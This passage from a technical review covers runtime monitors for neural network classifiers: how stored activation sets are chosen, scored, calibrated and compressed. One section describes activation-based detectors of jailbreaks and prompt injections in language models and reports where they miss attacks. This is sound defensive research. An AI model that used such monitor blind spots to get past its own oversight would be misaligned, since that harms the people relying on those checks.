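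The problem also occurs in high dimensions. For example, if two round Gaussian groups in 512 dimensions have centres 32 apart, a typical member of either group is an average of 38.6 from all the samples. An input halfway between the groups, with the same random variation, is an average of only 35.8 from them.

If the score averages over the whole set, no selection rule can correct this. Even with all ten values of the SENA example stored, the average distance is 18.4 for an input at 41 and only 16.0 for an input at 30, which lies in the gap between the groups. Any threshold that accepts the group around 40, which makes up 30% of the class, therefore also accepts inputs in the gap. Keeping the rare samples only moves the mean and widens the spread.

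Each score therefore requires something different of the reference set:

| Score | What the set must preserve | Stored members a separate group needs | Effect of one bad stored vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all | The mean and overall spread | No number is enough for a small, distant group | Slight |
| Nearest | Coverage of every valid region | One | Accepts everything close to it |
| k-th nearest | Local proportions, with k scaled to the size of the set | At least k | None, unless about k bad vectors lie together |

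Under an average score, the selection rule matters only if it changes the mean or the spread. A random subset roughly preserves both. The ten-value class has a mean of 28.8. Its four densest values have a mean of 15.5, which is about 13 too low. Greedy k-centre selection gives 35.5, about 7 too high, and kernel herding, which is meant to match the distribution, gives 22.0, about 7 too low. Greedy selection covers the class far better than herding does, but that brings no clear advantage under this score.

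K-centre selection suits the nearest distance because of its coverage bound, but it works poorly with the k-th nearest distance, since it may store only one member of a remote group when the score needs k. With 500 stored vectors and k = 10, each group needs at least 10 vectors, or 2% of the set. A random draw represents each group in about its share of the training data, so a builder who uses one can reduce k in proportion to the size of the set, as Sun and colleagues did.

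The reference set can also be a compromise between one mean and every sample. The average squared distance to the k nearest vectors equals the smallest value of ‖h − μ‖² + V over all groups of k stored vectors, where μ is a group's mean and V is the average squared distance of its members from μ. Listing every group is impractical, so Guibas and colleagues keep one group per sample, formed by the sample and its k − 1 nearest neighbours. They prove that the resulting distance is never below the exact one and at most 3.4 times as large. *The k-PDTM* (2018) uses a limited number of such pairs of μ and V.

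### A threshold fitted inside the filtered set

Filtering also changes the distances that SENA uses to compute its threshold. In the 512-dimensional Gaussian class, two vectors from the densest tenth are about 30.2 apart on average. An ordinary new input can come from anywhere in the class, and its average distance to the densest tenth is about 31.1. That difference of about 0.9 is large, because the average distance varies by only about 0.5 from one ordinary input to the next. A threshold that fits the stored vectors well is therefore too strict for new ones.

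SENA also sets its threshold using single distances between pairs of vectors, although its runtime score averages 500 distances. Single distances vary more than averages, so the "mean plus one standard deviation" of the pairwise distances doesn't correspond to any fixed false-alarm rate. The table shows the effect of both problems for the Gaussian class. The table's values are calculations, not published results, and they assume 13 misclassified vectors scattered like the rest of the class.

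| Stored vectors | Source of the threshold | α | Ordinary inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 500 | SENA's rule | 33.0 | 2.5% |
| Densest 500 | SENA's rule | 31.0 | 56% |
| Densest 500 | SENA's rule, no misclassified vectors | 33.4 | Almost none |
| Densest 500 | 95th percentile of the stored vectors' own average distances | 30.5 | 90% |
| Densest 500 | 95th percentile on new correct inputs | 32.0 | 5% |
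| Random 500 | 95th percentile on new correct inputs | 32.8 | 5% |

If the network made no training errors on a class, SENA sets that class's threshold to the largest pairwise distance, and the monitor rejects almost nothing. If a few errors are scattered among the correct vectors, SENA uses its other formula, and the monitor rejects more than half of the ordinary inputs. The errors supply only 6,500 of the 131,250 distances, so most of this change comes from the formula.

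A monitor that rejects 56% of correct predictions, as in the calculation, can't reach an MCC above 0.66 even if it catches every error. SENA scored higher than that in 12 of the 16 tests with new classes, so it must have rejected a smaller share of correct predictions in those tests. The misclassified vectors of a real network probably lie farther out than those in the calculation, so the overlap between the two sets of distances would start higher and raise α.

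In the last two rows, the densest 500 and the random 500 give nearly the same decisions, because both sets have the same centre and both scores rank inputs by distance from it. The large gap between them under SENA's rule comes from the threshold. If an experiment compares selection rules without resetting the threshold properly, a calibration error can look like a difference in the quality of the sets.

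### Errors that never reach the monitor

Ferreira and colleagues set the truck monitor's threshold using trucks that the network misclassified, although the monitor checks only inputs that the network classifies as trucks.

The threshold may therefore be too loose or too strict for the errors that matter. A ship that the network calls a truck lies on the truck side of the decision boundary, along with the correctly classified trucks. The ship may be closer to those trucks than a misclassified truck is, in which case SENA's calibration overstates how easy errors are to separate. Unfamiliar objects that the network calls trucks could lie nearly anywhere in the truck region.

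Images of other classes that the network misclassifies as "truck" would fit better, but the training set has few of them. The network of Guérin and colleagues makes 127 errors on its training set, which is only about 13 per monitor when grouped by predicted class. At 92% accuracy, it misclassifies about 800 of 10,000 images it was not trained on, an average of 80 per predicted class. A builder could add images of unfamiliar objects, but this would give up SENA's principle of using no out-of-distribution data, and the result would depend on the objects chosen.

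### Setting the threshold on held-out data

The way to fix the threshold problems is to choose the reference set first, then measure scores on images that were not used to train the network or choose the set. Training images left out of the set may also be unsuitable, because the network learned from them and their vectors may lie closer to the stored vectors than those of new images do.

Conformal calibration turns this into a procedure with a guarantee. For the truck monitor, the builder would:

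1. choose the stored truck vectors, the score and any setting such as k, and then leave them unchanged;
2. run held-out images through the network and keep the n trucks that it classifies correctly;
3. compute each one's score against the reference set and sort the scores;
4. set α to the ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where ε is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

*DANCE* (2026) uses the same rule for a nearest-neighbour classifier that returns a set of possible labels, and it keeps the reference and calibration samples separate.

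The guarantee requires the held-out trucks and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With n = 199 and ε = 5%, α is the 190th smallest score. The monitor raises a false alarm only if the new score is among the 10 highest of the 200, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. If scores can tie, the probability may be lower.

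Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, express the same test as a p-value:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one + 1) / (n + 1).

If five of the 199 scores are at least as large as the new one, p is 6/200, or 3%, and the monitor rejects the prediction. With n held-out trucks, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% limit requires at least 19 trucks and a 1% limit at least 99. With fewer, the monitor cannot reject any prediction. Their software can calibrate a detector that is already built, so it suits a monitor added to a finished network.

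Conformal calibration gives the same limit on false alarms however the reference set was chosen, whether as a dense core, a random draw or a k-centre set. Any difference between these sets is in their missed detections, so conformal calibration is a fair way to compare selection rules.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) tested a similar procedure on synthetic regions, one of them five-dimensional. It split 500 to 5,000 samples equally between stored anchors and calibration records. The share of valid points wrongly excluded was 0.6% to 1.1% for a 1% target, 4.9% to 5.2% for a 5% target, and 9.9% to 10.4% for a 10% target. The method excluded at least 93.6% of points outside the region. The valid points came from the same distribution throughout, so these tests confirm the arithmetic under ideal conditions.

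Conformal calibration also works with every score discussed here. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) credits Shafer and Vovk (2007) with introducing both the distance to the class mean and a nearest-neighbour score. Both measure distances within the calibration set. If such a score uses k-means centres, the builder has to recompute the clusters for every calibration sample to keep the samples exchangeable. With a separate reference set, the builder can compute the clusters once.

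### Where the guarantee stops

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. A builder has only one, and the threshold it gives may be too high or too low. With 199 held-out trucks, the monitor's false-alarm rate would lie between about 2.5% and 8.5% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, call the average guarantee relatively weak and develop stronger ones. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) adjusts the threshold to reject fewer inputs, so that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit with a chosen probability. By that reasoning, a builder who wants 90% confidence that the rate is at most 5% should use the 194th smallest of the 199 scores instead of the 190th. The average false-alarm rate then falls to 3%, but the monitor misses more errors.

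The average can also hide a group that the monitor always rejects. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't hold within each subpopulation and calibrates groups separately where needed. If a rare mode makes up 1% of the trucks, finding the minimum of 19 examples would take about 1,900 correctly classified held-out trucks, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 1,000 trucks. A separate threshold also can't help if the score rates the rare mode as less normal than the empty space around it, as SENA's does in the ten-value example.

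Exchangeability is hard to satisfy for a monitor in operation. Hennhöfer and colleagues cite time-ordered data as a typical violation. Consecutive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, so 199 frames from one drive contain far less information than 199 separate photographs. Fog or a new camera can also move the activation vectors of correct predictions away from the reference set, which raises the false-alarm rate above the limit. Using the calibration images to choose the best of several values of k also weakens the guarantee, because the threshold no longer comes from fresh data. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) describes a nearest-neighbour test that controls false detections even when it uses its own rule to select k.

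Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if the network rarely errs. Suppose a network errs on 1% of inputs, and the monitor flags 80% of those errors and 5% of correct predictions. About 86% of all alarms are then false. Methods that limit this share usually examine a batch of inputs together. Some decide on one input at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues describe these as more conservative.

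None of this limits how many errors the monitor misses. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates a robot's safety filter conformally and states that its guarantee covers only in-distribution data. To control misses, a builder has to calibrate on wrong predictions. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the share of fires that an alarm misses, and cites a method by Tong and colleagues that sets a threshold from the held-out scores of one class. For the truck monitor, that class would be the roughly 80 held-out images wrongly called "truck". If the monitor accepts only scores below the eighth smallest of these 80, it misses a new error of the same kind with a probability of 8/81, just under 10%. This threshold doesn't limit the false-alarm rate, and the limit on misses doesn't cover unfamiliar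 objects.

For a given limit on misses, the number of false alarms depends on how well the score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Shin and Kim (2026) tested this in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* on ImageNet classifiers with corrupted, unusual or redrawn images. With one vision transformer, the network's softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting wrong predictions, but the pooled k-th nearest distance had an AUROC of 0.49, which is no better than chance and which calibration can't fix.

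Shin and Kim's own detector, CANARY, stores vectors from correctly classified training images and measures the distance from a new input's vector to the 100th nearest stored vector in the predicted class. It first removes the 512 directions of greatest variance, and it uses correctly classified validation images to convert distances into percentiles. Combined with softmax confidence, it raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 on the weakest of three networks and by less than 0.001 on the vision transformer. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an input whose activation vector is typical of the wrong class. For example, if a ship's vector lies among those of ordinary trucks, a monitor that relies on distance alone would accept it with any of the three scores.

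## How small can the set be, and what does each reduction save?

How many vectors a monitor needs depends largely on the intrinsic dimension m of the activation vectors. Suppose that a monitor scores an input by the distance to its nearest stored vector. A small ball of radius r around a typical input contains a share of the training data that grows as r^m. The nearest of n stored vectors lies roughly where the ball is large enough to hold one of them, so the typical nearest distance is proportional to

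n^(−1/m).

Keeping a random tenth of the vectors therefore multiplies this distance by 10^(1/m), which is about 3.2 in two dimensions, 1.26 in ten and 1.12 in twenty. Halving the distance takes 2^m times as many vectors. The coverage radius of a k-centre set scales the same way, because a ball of half the radius has 1/2^m of the volume.

Thinning the set raises the scores of normal inputs by a larger factor than those of abnormal inputs, which were already far from the data. Refitting the threshold corrects for growth that affects all scores equally, but not for this difference. The table shows the effect for a class of 5,000 vectors, with distances in units of roughly the width of the data. The abnormal input lies half a unit from the surface that the data occupy, at a right angle to it. The values are calculated and ignore constant factors.

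| Intrinsic dimension | Normal input's nearest distance, 5,000 stored | The same, 500 stored | Abnormal distance divided by normal, 5,000 stored | The same, 500 stored | Vectors needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 | 4 times as many |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1 million times |

In two dimensions the distance more than triples, but the abnormal input still stands out clearly. In twenty dimensions the reduction makes little difference because even the full set separated the two inputs poorly. A size curve that stays flat down to a small share of the full set may therefore mean that the data are redundant, or that even the full set was too small to cover the region and no practical number of samples would be enough.

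The formula assumes that the density hardly changes within the ball, which fails when there are many dimensions and few samples. In the idealised 512-dimensional class, keeping a tenth of the samples raises the nearest distance by about 2%, while the formula gives 0.5%. The formula also describes only typical inputs. If the subset loses a whole rare mode, the distance for inputs in that mode jumps to the gap between modes, whatever m is. Reducing k along with the set, as Sun and colleagues did, almost eliminates the growth in distance.

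### A third of the activations

The best direct test on a classifier's activations comes from software testing. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) introduced two scores for how unusual a test input is to a network. The distance-based score is the distance from the input to the nearest training vector of the predicted class, divided by the distance from that vector to the nearest training vector of any other class. The likelihood-based score is the negative logarithm of a KDE.

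Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, computed the scores with fewer training vectors. They trained 100 copies of a network on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. They then measured how well each score told ordinary test images from two altered versions, one adversarial and one with corruptions such as changed contrast. With all the training vectors, the distance-based score had an average AUROC of 0.97 on the adversarial images and 0.84 on the corrupted ones. They reduced the set in three ways:

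- They drew vectors at random.
- They kept the vectors of each predicted class with the highest estimated density, on the reasoning that noise and outliers would be the last to enter.
- They removed near-duplicates, so that no two vectors of a class remained closer than a chosen distance ε.

Keeping a third of the vectors lowered AUROC on adversarial images by less than 1% with random selection or removal of near-duplicates, and by slightly more, but less than 2%, with selection of the densest vectors. On corrupted images, random selection did slightly better than the other two methods.

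The density rule here ranks vectors much as SENA does, so this experiment partly supplies the comparison with a random subset that the SENA paper lacks. The density filter does no better than random selection. This evidence is limited, however. MNIST is clean, so a filter has little noise to remove, and reducing the set to a third is a much milder cut than SENA's reduction to a tenth. The score also depends on single nearest vectors, and the AUROC measures how well it detects altered images rather than network errors. Weiss and colleagues ask for tests on noisier and less balanced data.

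Dropping two thirds of the vectors lowered the distance-based score's AUROC on adversarial images by only about 0.008, which was also its standard deviation across the 100 retrained networks. The likelihood-based score's AUROC varied more across networks, from 0.88 to 0.96, and fell somewhat more when vectors were dropped, but the score still worked well with half of them.

### Where does the curve bend?

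A reference set containing a third of the data is too large to show where a monitor starts to fail. *That's BAD* (Zhang, Suganuma and Okatani, 2023) tests smaller fractions with PatchCluster, a method related to PatchCore that detects defective products without any images known to be flawless. PatchCluster builds its bank from the same images it tests. The bank therefore contains every defective patch being tested, and perhaps similar defects, so PatchCluster averages the distances to the K nearest patches instead of using only the nearest one.

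They tested three versions of MVTec AD, the collection of product photographs. The mixed version has, on average, 273 flawless and 83 defective images per category. The test-only version has 31 flawless and 83 defective ones. The clean version uses a separate bank of flawless images, as PatchCore does. They chose the patches greedily for coverage and reduced K as the bank shrank. The figures are image AUROCs:

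| Retained share | K | Mixed images | Test images only | Clean bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 97.3% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| 25% | 25 | 97.5% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 10 | 97.2% | 94.3% | 98.6% |
| 1% | 5 | 90.5% | 76.1% | 97.7% |

The mixed curve is flat down to 10% and then drops by almost seven points. The clean bank shows no drop, even though 1% of it is only about 1,900 patches, against about 2,800 for the mixed bank, so the number of patches alone can't explain the failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a very small bank can't cover the scattered defective patches as well as the normal ones. Greedy selection probably makes this worse, given how strongly it over-represented defects in the tests by Chae and colleagues. The choice of K may also contribute. K shrinks in proportion to the bank from 100% down to 10%, but at 1% it is five times larger than proportional scaling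 would make it. A normal patch then needs five close neighbours in a bank whose members were chosen to be far apart.

Reducing the clean bank to 10% of its size raised AUROC by 0.9 points, more than any gain on the contaminated images, even though the clean bank contains no defects. This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the 25% bank slightly outperforms the full bank because selection partly filters out noise. Some other effect of thinning the bank or lowering K must contribute.

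The detector of AI-generated images in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) performs about as well with 1,000 reference photographs as with 10,000. Its network turns an image into 49 numbers, one per patch, and the detector's score falls as the image's average kernel similarity to the references, which are all real photographs, rises. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of references between 1,000 and 10,000 with five random seeds and measured the average AUROC over nine image generators. With one seed, it was 95.61% with 1,000 references and 95.65% with 10,000. Within any seed, changing the number of references changed the average AUROC by at most 0.11 points, while the difference between seeds was as large as 1.1 points.

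This is expected of an average, because the random error in the mean of R similarities shrinks as 1/√R. With 1,000 references, the error is already about 3% of the spread of a single similarity, and using 10,000 only reduces it to 1%. The result is encouraging for a score like SENA's, which also averages over its set, but it provides little evidence about a nearest-neighbour score. The test also starts at 1,000 references, so a builder can't tell from it whether 100 would be enough.

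### Monitors that store prompts

Some monitors for language models similarly use stored activations to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in content the model reads. The builder has examples of both harmless and malicious prompts, so these monitors store activations from both.

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes such a monitor for models that read text and images. It stores about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples. For each new prompt, it takes the activation vector at the last position in each of a range of layers, finds the 3 to 11 most similar stored examples in that layer, and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares across the layers. The monitor needs one pass through the model and can reject a prompt before the model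 writes anything. With Phi-3.5, the best of three models in the main comparison, its F1 score was 0.87.

The monitor keeps a copy of the reference set for every layer, so memory use grows with the number of layers. With Gemma-3, each vector has 2,560 values, so 65,000 vectors take 666 MB at 4 bytes per value. The image version uses 17 layers, which brings the total to 11.3 GB. These memory figures are calculated from the published settings. The image version is also slower. It took 1,024 ms to compare a prompt with the stored vectors, while the text version, which uses compressed vectors, took 217 ms for a 1,000-token prompt, including the model's own computation.

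Azov and colleagues cut the comparison time to under 50 ms without dropping any examples by projecting the vectors onto the 64 directions of greatest variance. The monitor performed nearly as well. By the same arithmetic, the memory falls from 11.3 GB to about 0.28 GB. Their sensitivity tests vary the number of neighbours, the number of directions and the range of layers, so they don't show whether the monitor needs 65,000 examples.

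*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses a learned projection to fewer dimensions, then compares a prompt's distances to harmless and malicious examples. It lists the projection and the distance calculations as the steps that take the most computation. Azov and colleagues gave this method the same 65,000 examples. It had a higher F1 score than SALLIE on Phi-3.5 but flagged 32% of harmless text prompts, compared with 0.5% for SALLIE.

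*JailDAM* (2025) tests the effect of memory size, though its memory holds descriptions of harmful concepts instead of training activations. AUROC rose sharply between 5 and 15 concepts per category of harm, stayed flat up to 40 and fell slightly by 100. Letting the memory adapt to incoming prompts raised AUROC by 0.05 on average. Once the memory had a few dozen entries per category, its contents evidently mattered more than its size.

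### Memory, time and the cost of selection

A smaller set can save memory and time per input, but choosing it may take extra computation. These three effects need to be considered separately because the same reduction can greatly change one and barely change another.

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) notes that random subsampling reduces the memory and running time of surprise adequacy proportionally, though both still grow at the same rate with the size of the training set.

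Memory always follows this rule, but time per input follows it only to the extent that the search takes up most of that time. In Weiss and colleagues' test on a notebook computer, the likelihood-based score took 4.24 seconds for 10,000 images with all the training vectors and 0.84 seconds with a tenth of them. If the time is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the set, the fixed part is about 0.46 seconds, and going down to 1% would save only another third of a second. In the test of AI-generated images, the whole benchmark took between 616 and 995 seconds, and the time did not clearly depend on the number of references because the image network accounted for most of it.

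Faster code can reduce computation time more than a smaller set does. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the distance-based score to process many inputs at once and use several processor cores. This cut the time for 10,000 images on a desktop computer from 132 seconds to 4 without removing any training vectors. It therefore makes sense to optimise the search before deciding that the set is too large.

Selection happens once, before deployment, but must be repeated if the network is retrained. A random draw requires no comparisons between vectors. Removing near-duplicates requires comparisons whose number grows, at worst, with the square of the number of vectors, and the builder may have to repeat the process to find the ε that gives the desired size. The benefit is that the coverage radius is at most ε if every deleted vector lies within ε of a stored one. Weiss and colleagues point out that the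 work for each class can run on a separate processor.

### Keeping every sample and compressing the search

A builder can also keep all the vectors and reduce the memory each one takes or the time needed to search them. An inverted-file index groups the vectors by k-means and stores a list of members for each centre. At runtime, the monitor finds the centres closest to the input and searches only their lists. With 1.28 million vectors, 1,000 centres and ten lists searched, this takes about 13,800 comparisons instead of 1.28 million. Graph indexes link each vector to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the input. Both kinds of index need the vectors in memory, and a graph also needs memory for its links.

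An index can return a vector that is farther away than the nearest one. As with a smaller set, this error can only raise the score, so it causes no additional misses if the threshold is unchanged. The error is more common in high dimension but does less harm, because the monitor uses only the distance and many other vectors are almost as close as the nearest.

The simplest form of quantisation rounds each value to one of 256 levels, which reduces its storage from 4 bytes to 1. In the idealised 512-dimensional class, with levels spread from −4 to 4, this rounding typically changes a nearest distance of 29 by only about 0.01.

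Product quantisation, which Jégou, Douze and Schmid published in 2011, goes further:

1. The builder cuts each vector into short pieces, for example 512 values into 64 pieces of eight.
2. For each position, k-means finds 256 typical pieces.
3. The monitor stores the number of the closest typical piece, which takes 1 byte. A vector of 2,048 bytes shrinks to 64.
4. At runtime, the monitor computes the distance from each piece of the input to the 256 typical ones once, and then adds up 64 table entries for every stored vector.

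If the replacement moves a stored vector by at most e, every distance to that vector changes by at most e. Unlike an index, which can only make distances too large, the replacement can also make them too small, so the builder has to set the threshold using scores from the compressed set.

The next table shows the results of applying these methods to the 1.28 million ImageNet vectors, each with 2,048 values. The product quantiser splits each vector into 256 pieces of eight values. All figures are calculated, and the last column gives the number of multiplications.

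| Reference set | Memory | Work per input | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors, exact search | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion multiplications | None |
| Random tenth | 1.05 GB | 0.26 billion multiplications | None |
| Greedy k-centre tenth | 1.05 GB | 0.26 billion multiplications | 3.4 × 10^14 |
| All vectors, inverted file | 10.5 GB | 28 million multiplications | 2.6 × 10^12 per round of k-means |
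| All vectors, 1 byte per value | 2.6 GB | 2.6 billion cheaper multiplications | One pass over the data |
| All vectors, product quantisation | 0.33 GB | 0.33 billion table look-ups | 7 × 10^11 per round of k-means |
| All vectors, 64 directions | 0.33 GB | 82 million multiplications | 5 × 10^12 |

Product quantisation and projection need less memory than storing a random tenth of the samples, and they keep an approximation of every sample, so a rare mode can't be missed by chance. Its detail can still be lost if the typical pieces or the 64 directions describe it poorly. Few studies of monitors have measured compressing samples against dropping them. In PatchCore, approximate search over the full bank was slower and less accurate than exact search over a greedily chosen 1% of it, so an index doesn't always help when the data are highly redundant.

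Small devices may need both product quantisation and a smaller set. Suppose an onboard computer has 1 MB to spare for a CIFAR-10 monitor. The full set takes 102 MB. Product quantisation reduces it to 3.2 MB, plus 0.5 MB for the typical pieces, which is still too much. Quantising only a tenth of the vectors brings the total to about 0.84 MB, which fits. An index would not help, because it saves no memory. Its search time may also vary from input to input, which makes it harder to guarantee a response within a fixed time.

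The monitor in *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) stores no samples, only one pattern of permitted ranges for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The ranges cover eight simple quantities, such as the largest activation in one layer. The monitor runs on a programmable chip without using any of the chip's memory blocks, and gives a result within two clock cycles. Counting alarms over successive inputs reliably detected damage to the network's weights that lowered accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the monitor could hardly tell unfamiliar or adversarial inputs from ordinary ones, which Sateesan and Dushku attribute to the eight quantities and not to the compact encoding.

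### Choosing the size from a curve

Because the bend in the curve depends on the data, the score and the selection rule, a builder has to measure it for each monitor. A percentage from another paper is at best a starting point. The following procedure uses held-out images, split into three parts:

1. Choose a series of sizes that double each time, such as 25, 50, 100 and so on up to the full class.
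2. At each size, build the reference set at least five times with different random seeds. For greedy selection, vary the starting vector. If the score uses the k-th nearest neighbour, change k in proportion.
3. Set each threshold anew on the first part of the images, at the same false-alarm rate every time, such as 5%.
4. On the second part, record the misses overall and for each kind of error, and the false alarms for each group of valid inputs.
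5. Plot these against size, with the average and the worst seed, and choose the smallest size after which no curve improves by more than a margin fixed in advance.
6. Set the final threshold on the third part, which had no influence on the choice.

Misses at a fixed false-alarm rate are a more useful measure here than AUROC, which also counts thresholds no operator would accept. The false-alarm rate has to be measured on data like the data the monitor will process in operation. Azov and colleagues set SALLIE's thresholds so that at most 0.1% of harmless validation prompts raised an alarm, but on the test prompts the false-alarm rate was 6% for text with Gemma-3 and 11% for images with Phi-3.5.

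Separate curves for each group matter because an average can stay flat while one group fails. If a small random set misses a group that makes up 1% of the data, the extra false alarms could easily be mistaken for noise in the overall rate, and a single draw would show the group as either covered or missed. SALLIE's results include a similar failure, but with missed attacks rather than false alarms. With Gemma-3, it caught 99% of the attacks from one collection of image-based injections and none of the 140 from another. A larger set might not have helped, since averaging the activations over all positions in the prompt, instead of using the last one, cut the misses on the second collection to 24%.

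The curves will be noisy. With 80 held-out errors for a class and a miss rate of 20%, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so a difference of one or two points between sizes is within the noise. Pooling all ten classes gives 800 errors and reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points. Testing every size on the same images and counting only the decisions that change also helps.

If misses are still falling when the set reaches the largest size that fits on the device, the builder can store each value in 1 byte instead of 4 and fit four times as many vectors in the same space. If misses fall as the set gets smaller, the full set probably contains harmful vectors, and it is better to inspect the samples that the smaller set left out than to simply adopt the smaller size.

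## Can a summary replace the stored samples?

A monitor can store a summary of the training activation vectors, such as the range of values each neuron took or the mean of each class, and check new vectors against that instead of against stored samples. Most summaries stay the same size however many training images there are, and checking against them is quick. But using a summary means assuming something about the shape of the region that correct predictions occupy. Stored samples can follow any shape, but the builder has to select them.

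### Which neurons were active?

The simplest summary records only which neurons were on. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input is positive. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that turns a layer's activations into a pattern with a one for each neuron above zero and a zero for the rest. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly. It accepts a prediction if the new pattern differs from a stored pattern of the predicted class in at most γ neurons (a Hamming distance of at most γ).

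With 40 neurons and γ = 2, each stored pattern represents 821 acceptable patterns. A binary decision diagram, a graph that merges the shared parts of patterns, stores them all compactly, and checking a new pattern takes at most one step per neuron. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the class score.

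They tested the monitor on a network that misclassified 1.19% of the handwritten digits in a validation set. The last column is calculated from their figures:

| γ | Images that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are real errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that at γ = 2 the monitor raises no alarm on most inputs, and nearly a third of the alarms it does raise flag real errors. But it also misses 84% of the errors.

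The patterns ignore how strongly a neuron responds, so 0.1 and 10 both count as on. They may also carry little information at a ResNet's penultimate layer, where each value is an average over positions in the image. That average is zero only if the neuron is off at every position, so most patterns could be nearly all ones.

### Boxes around the activations

Box monitors, such as outside-the-box in the SENA tests, also record how strongly each neuron responds, because each box stores a cluster's lowest and highest value for every neuron. *Outside the Box* uses k-means to form the clusters, adding clusters until one more would improve the fit by less than a set percentage. Checking a vector against a box takes two comparisons per neuron and no multiplications.

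On handwritten digits, checking 10,000 images against boxes in four layers took 2 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for on/off patterns in one layer. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, plus about 159 seconds for clustering, while building the patterns took 48 seconds. The pattern monitor ran out of its 8 GB of memory on a layer with 84 neurons.

Suppose a class has five training vectors of two values each: (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4). A single box around them runs from 1 to 5 in both directions. A new input with the vector (5, 1) falls inside the box, so the monitor accepts the prediction, although no training vector combines a high first value with a low second one.

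*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* proposes a measure of this empty space. The builder divides each side of the single box into as many equal parts as there are vectors, which gives 25 cells here. Coverage is the fraction of these cells that the smaller boxes touch. With three clusters, one box runs from 1 to 2 on both axes, one is the single point (3, 3), and one runs from 4 to 5 on both axes. They touch 4, 1 and 4 cells, so coverage is 36%, and the point (5, 1) is now outside every box.

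The measure is less useful in high dimensions. A box that spans 90% of the range of each of 512 neurons fills about 10^−23 of the total volume, so almost any set of smaller boxes looks tight. The resolution-box paper plots coverage for an output layer with just ten values.

The same monitor also uses boxes built from misclassified training images, grouped by predicted class. These boxes cover the errors that SENA's thresholds leave out. The monitor returns "uncertainty" when a vector lies in both kinds of box. In the test, with digits as normal images and clothes as unfamiliar ones, false alarms were rare but misses were numerous, and the monitor seldom returned "uncertainty". The network classified 99.76% of its training images correctly, so the extra boxes were built from only about 14 images per digit.

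Boxes can be both too loose and too strict in high dimensions. In the idealised class of 5,000 Gaussian vectors with 512 independent values, a vector with every value 2.5 standard deviations above the mean is almost certainly inside the box, yet it lies more than twice as far from the centre as typical samples. For each neuron, a new normal value falls outside the range of n earlier ones with probability 2/(n + 1). Over 512 neurons, a single box built from all 5,000 vectors therefore rejects 18% of normal inputs. A smaller box built from a cluster of 1,667 has fewer empty corners but rejects 46% of that cluster's normal inputs.

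Enlarging the boxes reduces false alarms. In one test on digits, *Outside the Box* reports that a 9% enlargement removed them all. The paper also tests octagons, which are tighter shapes that limit the sums and differences of pairs of neurons. Octagons need storage proportional to the square of the number of neurons, and they took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes. Boxes in four layers had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than octagons in one layer.

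### Means and a shared covariance

A Gaussian monitor stores the mean of each class and a covariance matrix, which records how much the values vary and which of them vary together. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the usual version. The builder subtracts each training vector's class mean from it and computes one covariance matrix Σ from the results for all classes. The score of a new vector h is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean,

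M(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean of class c. In effect, the monitor splits the deviation from the mean into perpendicular directions, divides the square of each part by the training variance in that direction, and adds up the results. A deviation counts for more where the training vectors vary little.

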